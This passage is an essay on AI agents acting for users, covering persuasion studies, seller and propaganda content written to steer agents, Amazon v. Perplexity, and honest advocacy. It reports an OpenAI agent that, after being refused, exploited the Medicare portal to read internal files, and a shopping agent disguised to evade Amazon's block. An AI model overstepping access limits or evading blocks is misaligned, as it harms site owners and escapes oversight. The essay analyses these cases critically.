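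The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, talking to Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to talk at length with a stranger, and £1 is a small stake. Unlike the AI in these experiments, an agent talks to the same person every day. The most important gap for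 agents is that the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

The book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues is a useful test of the hidden-influence account. If manipulation has to be hidden, the warning and the "Sponsored" labels seem to have turned the chatbot's persuasion into ordinary salesmanship without significantly reducing its effect. Susser and colleagues could answer that the labels disclosed the sponsor but not the technique, which relied partly on describing rival books unfavourably. One result supports this answer: after the researchers explained everything, the share of people who kept their book fell about as much in the labelled group as in the other groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, so people in the labelled group evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

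### Sellers who write for AI readers

Parties other than the developer can steer what an agent tells its user. Sellers, for example, now have reason to write for the software that shops for their customers, as well as for the customers themselves.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what such software responds to. It showed an agent eight products in two rows of four, with instructions to buy one for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so that they could measure the effect of each. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability that the agent picks product *j* is

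exp(U_j) ÷ [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)].

The score U adds up the effects of a product's position, badges, price, rating, number of reviews and general appeal. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to the score. That multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.9, so a 10% chance of selection rises to about 24%.

| Change to a product that starts with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
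|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents discounted advertising slightly and weighed the shop's own endorsement heavily. They also favoured the top row, though they disagreed about the best column. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much, and the preference persisted when they received a plain list instead of a web page. A shop that controls the layout and the badges can therefore influence agents without saying anything to their users.

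The models also made mistakes in simple comparisons. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in nearly 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%.

To test what sellers could do, Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite the description of one product to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. The others raised the share of trials in which the agents bought the product by 9 to 24 percentage points. The average gain across all trials was 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the agent. These gains may not last if every seller does the same, which the researchers did not test because they changed only one description at a time.

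All three agents date from 2025, and the shop had no detailed product pages. The study also has no human comparison group, and people favour the top of a page too. Newer agents may well choose better, but an update can change a bias without removing it. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

A rewrite that makes a real feature easier to find helps the agent and its user, and is no more manipulative than clear writing. But if a rewrite gives the agent no new information about the product and works only because the model responds favorably to certain phrasing, it fits Klenk's description of influence that doesn't reveal reasons, although the target is software. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of rewrite, so the gains don't show how much of this tuning would be objectionable.

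### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Propagandists have also begun to write for AI. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than sway readers directly. The researchers who named this practice "LLM grooming" were more cautious in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, where they called that intent "potential".

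Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in early tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chatbots spread false information about twice as often as a year earlier. Developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to decline questions, which improved some answers but led others to draw on bad sources.

A newer test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had better results. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. They counted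 an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, assessed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted how often each failed to challenge a falsehood at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links did, though most still debunked the stories. Google's summaries usually succeeded, but Bing's usually didn't.

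Thirty questions in English are a small sample, and Google objected that the questions were rare and that some "failed" answers contained useful context. One such answer, from Meta AI, shows why the scoring was strict. It attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and did not say until the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped, that it could find no official confirmation. The improvement since 2025 is also uncertain because the two tests used different questions and scoring.

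Chatbots did much worse with covert campaign material in American elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises an audit that NewsGuard published in Politico that September. NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about elections covered by twelve partisan sites designed to look like local newspapers. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer called a cited site partisan. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers. Because the prompts were about elections these sites had covered, the audit doesn't show how often ordinary voters encounter the sites. NewsGuard also sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside chatbots, so it gains if people think they need one.

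A separate test found a similar result for ChatGPT. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) examined a network of 37 sites whose operator is unknown. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, presented itself as a Michigan news outlet but had published only 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of 37 answers about the races. It also cited the network for all five city council candidates NPR asked about. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. NPR asked each question only once, and asking again could produce different results.

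The contrast between the two kinds of test makes sense, because a chatbot with web access can find reports that contradict a false story about a monastery. The Kalamazoo Beacon's stories may contain no false statements. They linked to voting records and mainstream news, but the Beacon concealed who had selected the facts and why. Checking each claim wouldn't reveal that, just as it wouldn't reveal that a summary of Mara's letter had left out the doctor's note. The problem is probably worst where little else has been written, as with city council candidates or a small insurer's appeal rules.

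### Who is wronged when the agent is deceived

Suppose Mara's agent looks for advice on appeals and finds a website that appears to be a patients' guide. A company that sells medical assessments runs the site and wrote the guide for AI readers. The guide says that insurers tend to ignore notes from family doctors. The agent tells Mara that her doctor's note probably won't be enough, and she pays $150 for an assessment she didn't need.

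The agent has believed something false, in whatever sense it believes things, but it has lost nothing, as far as anyone knows. The natural view is that the company wronged Mara, even though it never addressed her and doesn't know she exists:

1. Someone who tampers with an instrument in order to mislead the people who rely on it wrongs those people. A shopkeeper who adjusts his scales wrongs his customers, not the scales.
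2. The company wrote the page so that agents would pass its claim on to users who would then pay.
3. Mara relied on her agent and paid.
4. So the company wronged Mara.

The agent's freedom to ignore the page doesn't excuse the company, even if the company tampered with nothing and only published the page. People who plant a false story in a newspaper wrong the readers it deceives, even though the editor was free to reject it. The page differs from ordinary advertising because the company disguised its interest from the one reader, human or software, that could have warned Mara about it.

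A harder objection is that the developer is at fault, not the company, because it released an agent that mistakes a sales page for a patients' guide. If the developer knew that its agents could easily be misled this way and did nothing, it failed Mara too. That doesn't excuse the company, because two parties can wrong the same person in different ways.

Others may also have a complaint. Mara's insurer now has a reputation for ignoring doctors' notes, and an honest clinic may have lost a patient. In an election, even more people may have a complaint, because the result also binds those who never used a chatbot.

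The agent could have prevented much of the harm by attributing the claim to its source instead of presenting it as its own. It might have written, "One website says insurers tend to ignore notes from family doctors. I can't tell who runs it, and your insurer's letter says a note may be enough." Mara could then have called the insurer before paying for the assessment.

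## Whether an agent may enter where its user may

Mara's agent could check what it read about doctors' notes against the insurer's own appeal rules, but those rules are behind a log-in on the insurer's website. Mara has an account and may open the page herself. The website's terms forbid automated log-ins, so it is less clear whether she may use software to open it for her.

The agent could easily enter a site without asking anyone. As the technology blog Educated Guesswork explains, an agent built into a browser acts as the user and uses the same links, buttons and form fields that she would. The site doesn't have to provide anything for the agent, and the site's owner may not want the agent there.

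### The argument for access

The case for letting the agent in is short:

1. Mara may use the service.
2. What a person may do, she may do through a helper.
3. The agent is her helper.
4. So the agent may use the service for her.

Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon has sued over a shopping agent, relies on the same idea. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes a company statement as saying, "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user."

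The first premise is true, but Mara's permission has limits, and she can't give her agent permission she doesn't have. An insurer that lets her see her own claims hasn't let her see her neighbour's, just as a shop's invitation to customers doesn't extend to the stockroom.

The second premise is false as a general rule, because some permissions are personal. A candidate can't send someone else to sit her exam, and a gym member can't send a friend in her place. The exam is meant to test the candidate's own ability, so a substitute would defeat its purpose. The gym set its price by how much one person can exercise, but it could sell a more expensive membership that covers friends.

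An insurer's portal exists to get claims settled. Apart from the declaration that Mara has to sign, little depends on who does the typing, unlike in an exam. If her permission to use the portal doesn't extend to an agent, that is because the insurer chose to limit it, and the ban is justified only to the extent that the insurer has good reasons for it.

The third premise also has a problem. A company runs the agent that Mara thinks of as hers, and the same company runs agents for many other people. An institution that doesn't object to a customer's helper may still have a serious objection to a company that sends millions of them.

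### Four kinds of helper

A screen reader reads a web page aloud to someone who can't see it. It ignores the layout and can press buttons on the user's instructions, and hardly anyone thinks it needs the site's consent. In a court brief supporting Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, joined Firefox's maker Mozilla and three other organisations in using this example. They warned that Amazon's position would let websites forbid screen readers and password managers. That is a strong objection to letting sites ban any tool they dislike, but it doesn't show that all tools are alike. Someone with a screen reader still visits each page at her own pace and makes each choice herself, and she may have no other way to use the site.

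A personal shopper makes many of the choices for her client. Shops usually welcome her because she spends money, but if a shop tells her to leave, she has to go, even though the shop might be petty or foolish and her client may still come in. The client's permission to enter doesn't pass automatically to a person the client hires, and it would be odd if it passed more easily to software.

An ad blocker lets people read a site without seeing the adverts that fund it. Many people consider this fair, since nobody who opens a web page promises to look at the adverts. Others object that it takes free content from publishers who can't afford to keep giving it away. Publishers can settle the matter for their own sites by asking readers to turn the blocker off or pay.

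The ticket-buying program is the best counterexample to the second premise. In a comment published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case, Ticketmaster v. RMG. The facts are murky, but as he reads them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many internet addresses, which made them harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Any fan may buy a ticket, and a person could have made each purchase by hand, but together the purchases took tickets from the fans whom the seller's limits protected.

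The ticket program changes a great deal for the institution and its other customers, while the screen reader changes almost nothing. A better second premise would be that a person may act through a helper unless there is a good reason to limit the permission to that person, or the helper's involvement imposes something on others that they could reasonably refuse.

### Why institutions refuse

Amazon says that applications that buy things for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. It compares them to food-delivery apps, which work with restaurants that have agreed to take part. The comparison is fair to the company behind an agent but less fair to the user, who might reply that she has sent a neighbour to collect her dinner, and that no restaurant would ask the neighbour for a contract. An agent resembles both the neighbour and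 the delivery company, so whether a service may refuse it depends on the particular reasons for refusing, not on the analogy.

**Security.** Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replies in its brief that the user's password stays on her computer and never reaches Perplexity. Both statements could be true, because terms often permit more than the software does. A proposed class action from November 2026 alleges that Perplexity's browser sent the company the full address of every page users visited, even after they had switched off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*.

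People may generally take risks with their own data, so a shop that bans agents only to protect customers from their own choices is being paternalistic. The shop has a better case for a ban if it would have to refund fraudulent orders, or if a hijacked agent could reach other customers' records. Even then, it could often reduce the danger by giving agents a separate log-in with fewer powers.

**Cost at scale.** Mara might look up her claim once a week. Her agent could look every five minutes at no cost to her, but if a million agents did the same, the insurer would need more servers and policyholders would pay for them. Because this objection is to the number of visits, a limit on visits would answer it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Amazon case, lists such limits among the technical measures websites can use.

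**Concealed identity.** Amazon says that Perplexity stopped its agents from shopping on Amazon's site when first asked, but that by August 2025 a new agent was logging in to customers' accounts and presenting itself as an ordinary user of Google's Chrome browser. Amazon says it blocked the agent and Perplexity then released a version that got around the block (Transport Topics, *Amazon Demands Perplexity Stop AI Tool's Purchasing Ability*). The AI Agent Index, an MIT project that documents agents' features, also found no published way for websites to identify the agent.

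A site can't limit, secure itself against or complain about visitors it can't recognise, so concealment makes every other problem worse. But a site that can recognise agents can also shut them out for bad reasons, such as protecting an agent of its own. Engadget notes that Amazon demonstrated its own agent, Buy for Me, in April 2025. That gives Perplexity a grievance it can argue in public or in court, but not much of an excuse for disguise, which also prevents the site from refusing agents for good reasons.

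**Control of presentation.** Amazon objects in its letter that Perplexity's agent doesn't offer shoppers the option of adding a product to an existing delivery, which can speed up deliveries and reduce the number of shipments. This is a weak reason to refuse the agent, because a shop may present its goods as it likes but can't make customers look at everything it presents, and customers who want the delivery option can shop for themselves. An institution has a stronger complaint when an agent misreports it or gives it no credit, but accurate reporting would address that without a ban.

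**Lost attention or payment.** Perplexity says Amazon is really protecting its advertising and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Even if that is true, Amazon still gets paid when an agent buys something, but a newspaper whose free articles depend on advertising may get nothing from an agent's visit.

### What AI answers have done to publishers

The most widely cited traffic figures of 2026 come from a January report by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The data covered more than 2,500 news sites and came from Chartbeat, a company that measures audiences for publishers. Visits to these sites from Google searches were 33% lower in November 2025 than a year earlier, and 38% lower in the United States. The institute also surveyed 280 media leaders, who expected their search traffic to fall by 43% on average over the next three years.

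The survey records the fears of people with a stake in the matter. The traffic data are better evidence, but they don't separate the effect of AI answers from the effects of changes in Google's rankings or in readers' habits. Google disputes the general picture and said in August 2025 that the total clicks it sends to websites were "relatively stable". In Pew Research Center's browsing study, people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when an AI summary appeared, so the summaries probably explain part of the fall in traffic.

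All of this concerns search engines, not agents acting for particular users. But an agent that reads an article and summarizes it for its user has much the same effect on the publisher, because the user gets the gist without seeing the adverts.

No individual reader owes a newspaper her attention, but if most readers send software to read for them, the free articles will disappear for everyone, including those readers. Publishers therefore have a good reason to charge agents or turn them away, and an agent that gets in anyway takes the article on terms the publisher refused to offer.

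### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts have had to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an American anti-hacking statute from 1986, to these questions. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief, Congress was worried at the time about scenarios like the one in the film *WarGames*, where a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war.

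Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Only the browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar Californian law. Amazon's terms already prohibited robots and data-gathering tools (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and it had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't welcome. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a party until the court decides the case. She found that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not the account holders had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules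 on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). This amounts to rejecting the argument for access, which relies on the customer's permission. Perplexity appealed, and temporary stays kept the injunction from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's computers, Stockopedia reports. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a customer's address. Amazon replied that no ordinary browser feature takes instructions from its maker's servers about where to click, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*.

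On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. Its reasoning had three steps:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
2. Perplexity is a company and could be, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.
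3. The user's browser did communicate with them, so the user is the one who accessed Amazon.

The court had to deal with its own earlier decision in Facebook v. Power Ventures, which found a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to be sent through Facebook, even though users had agreed. Ropes & Gray explains that the earlier decision focused on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that the company had accessed Facebook's computers.

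The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for shopping with an AI browser. It also thought the injunction would have reduced consumer choice and held back a new technology.

The judges limited their decision. They wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. Their conclusion depended on how Comet worked, so the result might differ for an agent that contacts a shop from its developer's servers. They added in a footnote that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service for users.

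That footnote could matter a great deal. In an earlier dispute, hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, won on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and according to Ropes & Gray the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Amazon shifted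 from hacking law to contract law. Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that Muse was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended suit. On 1 December the judge dismissed part of it but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). If the assistant works differently on those devices, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about whose computer contacts Amazon may not protect Perplexity there. No trial has yet tested either side's account of the facts.

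### What the ruling leaves open

Morally, the ruling helps the argument for access less than it seems to. If the user is the one who enters and the agent is her tool, nobody needs to ask whether her permission passes to a helper. But a rule against the tool is then a condition of her own permission, like a museum's rule against tripods, and she can't answer it by saying that she is allowed in.

She could answer that she never really agreed to the condition. People rarely read terms of service, so Amazon can't put much moral weight on customers' acceptance of them. But if she has read a message on the screen that the shop doesn't allow her agent, and she sends it back in disguise, she can't say she didn't know. She would have to argue that the rule itself is unreasonable.

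The legal test also depends on where the browser runs, which matters little ethically. If Perplexity moved the browser from the user's laptop to its own data centre, and the agent made exactly the same clicks, the company might then count as accessing Amazon under the CFAA. Amazon would have nearly the same reasons to object as before, though it would worry somewhat more about where the passwords are. The courts have good reason to read the statute narrowly, since people can go to prison for violating it, but an act that falls outside a criminal law can still wrong someone.

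### Refusals that software can read

Websites have had a way to ask software to stay out since 1994, when the engineer Martijn Koster proposed what became robots.txt. This plain text file, kept at a fixed address on a site, lists the parts of the site that automated programs should not visit. Its rules can apply to all such programs or only to those it names. Programs can ignore the rules, and the formal standard, published in 2022, states that they are not a form of access authorisation.

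Koster designed robots.txt for crawlers, programs that work their way through the web collecting pages. It is debatable whether the file also covers an agent that fetches one page because a user asked for it. Google says that its own tools generally ignore robots.txt when a user has requested the fetch. An honest agent would consider what the site's owner evidently meant. Ignoring the file is reasonable if it is old and its author only wanted to keep search engines out of a photo archive, but not if it explicitly forbids an AI company's user-requested visits.

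Agents also need a way to identify themselves. A browser normally sends each site a short label, the user-agent string, that gives its name and version. Any program can copy Chrome's label, so the string identifies only agents whose operators choose to be identified. A newer proposal, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures. The company behind an agent publishes a key, the agent signs its requests with a matching secret key, and the site checks the signature against the published key. Outsiders can't easily forge the signature, but the company can leave it off.

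A signature shows which company runs the agent. It doesn't show that Mara sent the agent or that the agent is loyal to her, which is closer to what Kapoor and colleagues want their proposed credentials to certify. Signatures also make it easier for sites to block agents selectively, so developers will have more reason to sign their agents if sites set limits and conditions than if sites block the agents outright.

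One could argue that an agent wrongs no one by ignoring a refusal if its user could have made the same visit in person. Either way, the institution has served one page to one person who was entitled to see it.

One problem is that an agent's visits often differ from the ones its user would make. A person who wants a toaster might look at three shops, while her agent looks at fifty, so forty-seven shops serve a visit she would never have made. And when her agent reads a newspaper's site for her, she doesn't see the adverts.

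Even if the agent replaces a single visit by its user and puts no burden on the institution, sending it against the institution's wishes could still be wrong, just as it is wrong to take a harmless short cut through a garden after the owner has asked people not to. Owners don't have to prove damage before they can say no. This seems right for a small shop or a personal blog, which the user can do without. It is less convincing for a benefits office, a court or an insurer that already has her money. She can't go elsewhere, so the institution owes her a usable way to deal with it and a decent reason for refusing to let an agent help her.

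### An agent in the Medicare portal

In September 2026 the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the agent had been researching public medical spending, which makes it sound as though a curious member of the public had sent it.

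Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the incident happened during a training exercise on questions about Australian health data and government spending.

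Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare portal, was refused again, and found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says that it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and that its models "took actions we did not intend". Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't notify the agency responsible until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later.

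The argument for access fails here at its first premise, because no user had asked for the files and OpenAI had no permission to see them that it could have passed on. An Australian taxpayer could not have given the agent permission either, since taxpayers may read the published statistics but not the server's program files. The same objection does not apply to three other Australian government sites that OpenAI's models visited during the exercise, where officials say the models saw only public information and were authorised to do so.

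The agent did not have permission to enter just because the portal required no password. The missing password was a fault, and the agent had already been refused access before finding it. The incident is more serious than an agent overlooking a line in robots.txt, because these files were closed to all outsiders, whether or not they used software.

A consumer agent should have better safeguards, but it has the same basic structure, in which a model pursues a goal and tries another route when one fails. Mara wants that persistence when a form rejects her phone number, but not when the insurer has decided to keep software out. If she tells her agent to find out why the insurer denied her claim, her instruction doesn't distinguish between a technical failure and a refusal of access. The developer has to train the agent to stop when the insurer refuses it access and to tell her.

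### The insurer's ban on automated log-ins

Mara's case is harder than the Medicare one because she is entitled to see everything her agent is trying to access. The insurer may have several reasons for the ban, some stronger than others.

| Reason | How far it applies to Mara's agent | What could answer it without a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Strongly, since the account holds medical records and bank details | A separate log-in that can't change payment details |
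| Cost at scale | Hardly at all for one appeal | A limit on visits |
| Concealed identity | Only if the agent poses as Mara at her keyboard | A signed request |
| Control of presentation | Slightly, if the insurer wants her to see warnings or declarations | The agent shows her those pages |
| Lost attention or payment | Not at all, since she has paid her premium | Nothing needed |

So the insurer has one strong reason, which would justify conditions on agents' access more easily than a complete ban. Federal rules already require some American insurers, including those selling plans on the national marketplace, to let members choose apps to fetch their claims data through a separate channel. An agent could use that channel to read about Mara's claim, but not to file her appeal.

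If her insurer offers nothing like this, the ban is probably too broad, but that doesn't mean her agent should evade it. The agent can write the appeal and let Mara log in and upload it, which takes her ten minutes. It can also help her post the appeal, or ask the insurer whether she may authorise software to use her account. With these easy, lawful options, she loses little by respecting even a poor rule, whereas if she breaks it, the insurer might lock her account in the middle of the appeal. Her agent should tell her about the ban and that risk before it does anything, because it has read the terms and she hasn't.

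An agent should certainly not tick a box that says "I am not a robot". Logging in without disclosing that it is an agent conceals what it is, but ticking the box also gives a false answer to a direct question.

The case for letting Mara's agent log in is stronger if she can't use the portal herself. Suppose she has had an operation on her hand, the insurer accepts appeals only online, and the 180 days end tomorrow. Her agent would then do for her roughly what a screen reader does for a blind customer. If a friend can type for her, she should ask the friend. If nobody can, and the insurer doesn't answer her request for an exception, she has a good case for letting the agent log in once, file the appeal, and state in it that software submitted it and why. The insurer might still reject the appeal for breaking its terms, so Mara herself must decide whether to take that risk.

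## Honesty and advocacy when the agent speaks for the user

The agent still has to write Mara's appeal, whoever uploads it, and she has three requests. Her knee pain is about four on a scale of ten, and she wants the letter to say eight. She missed one physiotherapy session and would rather the insurer didn't hear about it. Her policy lists the physiotherapy rule under "treatment", and she wants to argue that a scan isn't treatment. The agent thinks this argument is weak, because another clause explicitly applies the rule to scans.

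### Lying, misleading, withholding and bluffing

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul defines lying, roughly, as saying something you believe to be false in a setting where you are vouching for its truth. Actors don't lie on stage because nobody takes them to be vouching for their lines.

Misleading means causing a false belief without saying anything false. In one of Saul's examples, a dying woman asks a visitor whether her son is well. The visitor saw him yesterday but knows that he has since died in an accident. If she truthfully answers, "I saw him yesterday and he was happy and healthy", she misleads the woman without lying. Saul argues that misleading isn't generally any better than lying, though many people would find the visitor's answer kinder or more honest than a lie. In another of her examples, a man cooks for a guest with a deadly peanut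 allergy, uses peanut oil, and assures her that the dish contains no peanuts. It would be absurd to give him credit for choosing a true sentence.

Withholding means leaving something unsaid, which can mislead if the silence changes what the rest of the message suggests. Otherwise it is wrong only if the other side was entitled to the information. Bluffing means giving a false picture of one's intentions or limits while bargaining, as when a seller falsely claims he won't go below a certain price. People who defend bluffing say everyone expects it, so nobody is vouching for what they say.

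### Mara's three requests

The agent can't feel Mara's pain, so it should normally take her word for how much her knee hurts. But she has told it four, so it would be lying if it wrote eight in the letter. It could avoid the false number by writing that pain has kept her awake at night, but that happened only once, in March, and by Saul's argument this would be no better. The agent can instead ask Mara what the pain stops her from doing. If she takes the stairs one at a time and has given up cycling to work, the agent can write that, and a reviewer will probably learn more from it than from a number. Exaggerating her pain also wouldn't fix the missing paperwork.

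Whether the agent must mention the missed session depends on what the letter claims. "Mara attended every session" would be a lie. "Mara had physiotherapy from 3 March to 14 April" is true, and if she missed one session out of twelve, it isn't misleading in any way that matters, because most people would still call that six weeks of physiotherapy. The agent may leave the session out unless the insurer asks about absences. But if she had missed two whole weeks, the same dates would lead the insurer to believe she had met its condition when she hadn't. The agent would then have to say that she did four weeks and argue for an exception.

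Pressing the weak argument is the easiest request to grant. An argument invites the reader to judge it, and the insurer has the policy in front of it. The agent mustn't add false support, such as an invented court decision. Bailey, in *Clean Look, Costly Flaws*, describes a dispute with the insurer State Farm in which roughly a third of the citations in an AI-assisted brief were flawed, and the court imposed more than $31,000 in sanctions. The agent also mustn't hide the clause from Mara, who needs to know how weak the argument is before she relies on it. An employment lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *How AI Is Creating Unrealistic Expectations In Employment Disputes* says that some people have rejected sensible settlements because a chatbot overrated their claims, and then lost. (His firm sells the advice they did without.)

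Mara might also want to threaten a complaint to the regulator when she doesn't intend to make one. If she hasn't ruled it out, her agent can usually avoid the bluff without weakening her position much by writing that she *may* complain. If the insurer offers her $700, the agent can ask for the full $1,400 without revealing that she would take $900, since a demand isn't a statement of fact. It shouldn't say that she has hired a lawyer when she hasn't, because the insurer has no reason to treat that as a bargaining move.

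### Fried's defence of the partisan lawyer

Someone might object that all this is too scrupulous for an advocate. Lawyers defend people they believe to be guilty and defeat honest creditors on technicalities, and most people think the profession is respectable. In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), the legal scholar Charles Fried asked whether a lawyer who keeps to the traditional role leads a life worthy of moral approval. His argument that she does goes roughly like this:

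1. People may give their friends more care than strangers, even when strangers need it more.
2. They may do so because their own lives and relationships matter, and they aren't just instruments for producing the most good overall.
3. A lawyer is a friend for a limited purpose. She makes the client's interests her own in his dealings with the law, which is too complicated for him to handle alone.
4. So she may put his legal interests ahead of other people's, even if he doesn't deserve to win.

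Fried limits his defence to the harm that follows when a client uses a right the law gives him. It does not cover wrongs the lawyer does personally, such as lying to someone or humiliating a witness, so even the most famous argument for partisanship does not justify Mara's agent in writing "eight".

The friendship analogy doesn't justify everything else either. It explains why a lawyer may spend her time on one client when others need her more, but people aren't normally allowed to harm strangers for a friend's sake. It also fits an AI agent badly, because one developer sells the same agent to millions of people, some of whom are in dispute with each other. The part about complicated rules applies better to AI agents, since Mara has rights under her policy that she could easily lose without help.

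### Luban and Applbaum on roles

David Luban, a philosopher of law, argued in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that appealing to a role is only the start of a justification. A lawyer who excuses an act by her role has to show that her duties require the act, that the role requires those duties, that the institution needs the role, and that the institution does enough good to outweigh its harms. Luban thinks the last step is weak for much of civil litigation, because nobody has shown that courts with partisan lawyers find the truth better than the alternatives. The best case for keeping them is that they do about as well and would be hard to replace. A weak justification can excuse only small departures from ordinary morality. Luban accepts a much stronger excuse in criminal defence, where one person faces the power of the state.

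Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, tests the arguments professionals use to defend their conduct by applying them to Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king for years and later guillotined him for the Revolution. Sanson could say that his office was necessary, that others had made the decision, and that someone else would do the work if he resigned. Lawyers use similar arguments. If these arguments excuse lawyers, they also seem to excuse Sanson for killing whomever the government of the day sent him. Applbaum also rejects the idea that a role changes what an act is, so a deception described as "zealous advocacy" still deceives someone.

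A fair trial is a better institution than the Terror, as a defender of partisan lawyers can point out. But that defence depends on how good the institution is, not on the lawyer's role, so Mara's agent doesn't gain a lawyer's permissions just by calling itself her advocate.

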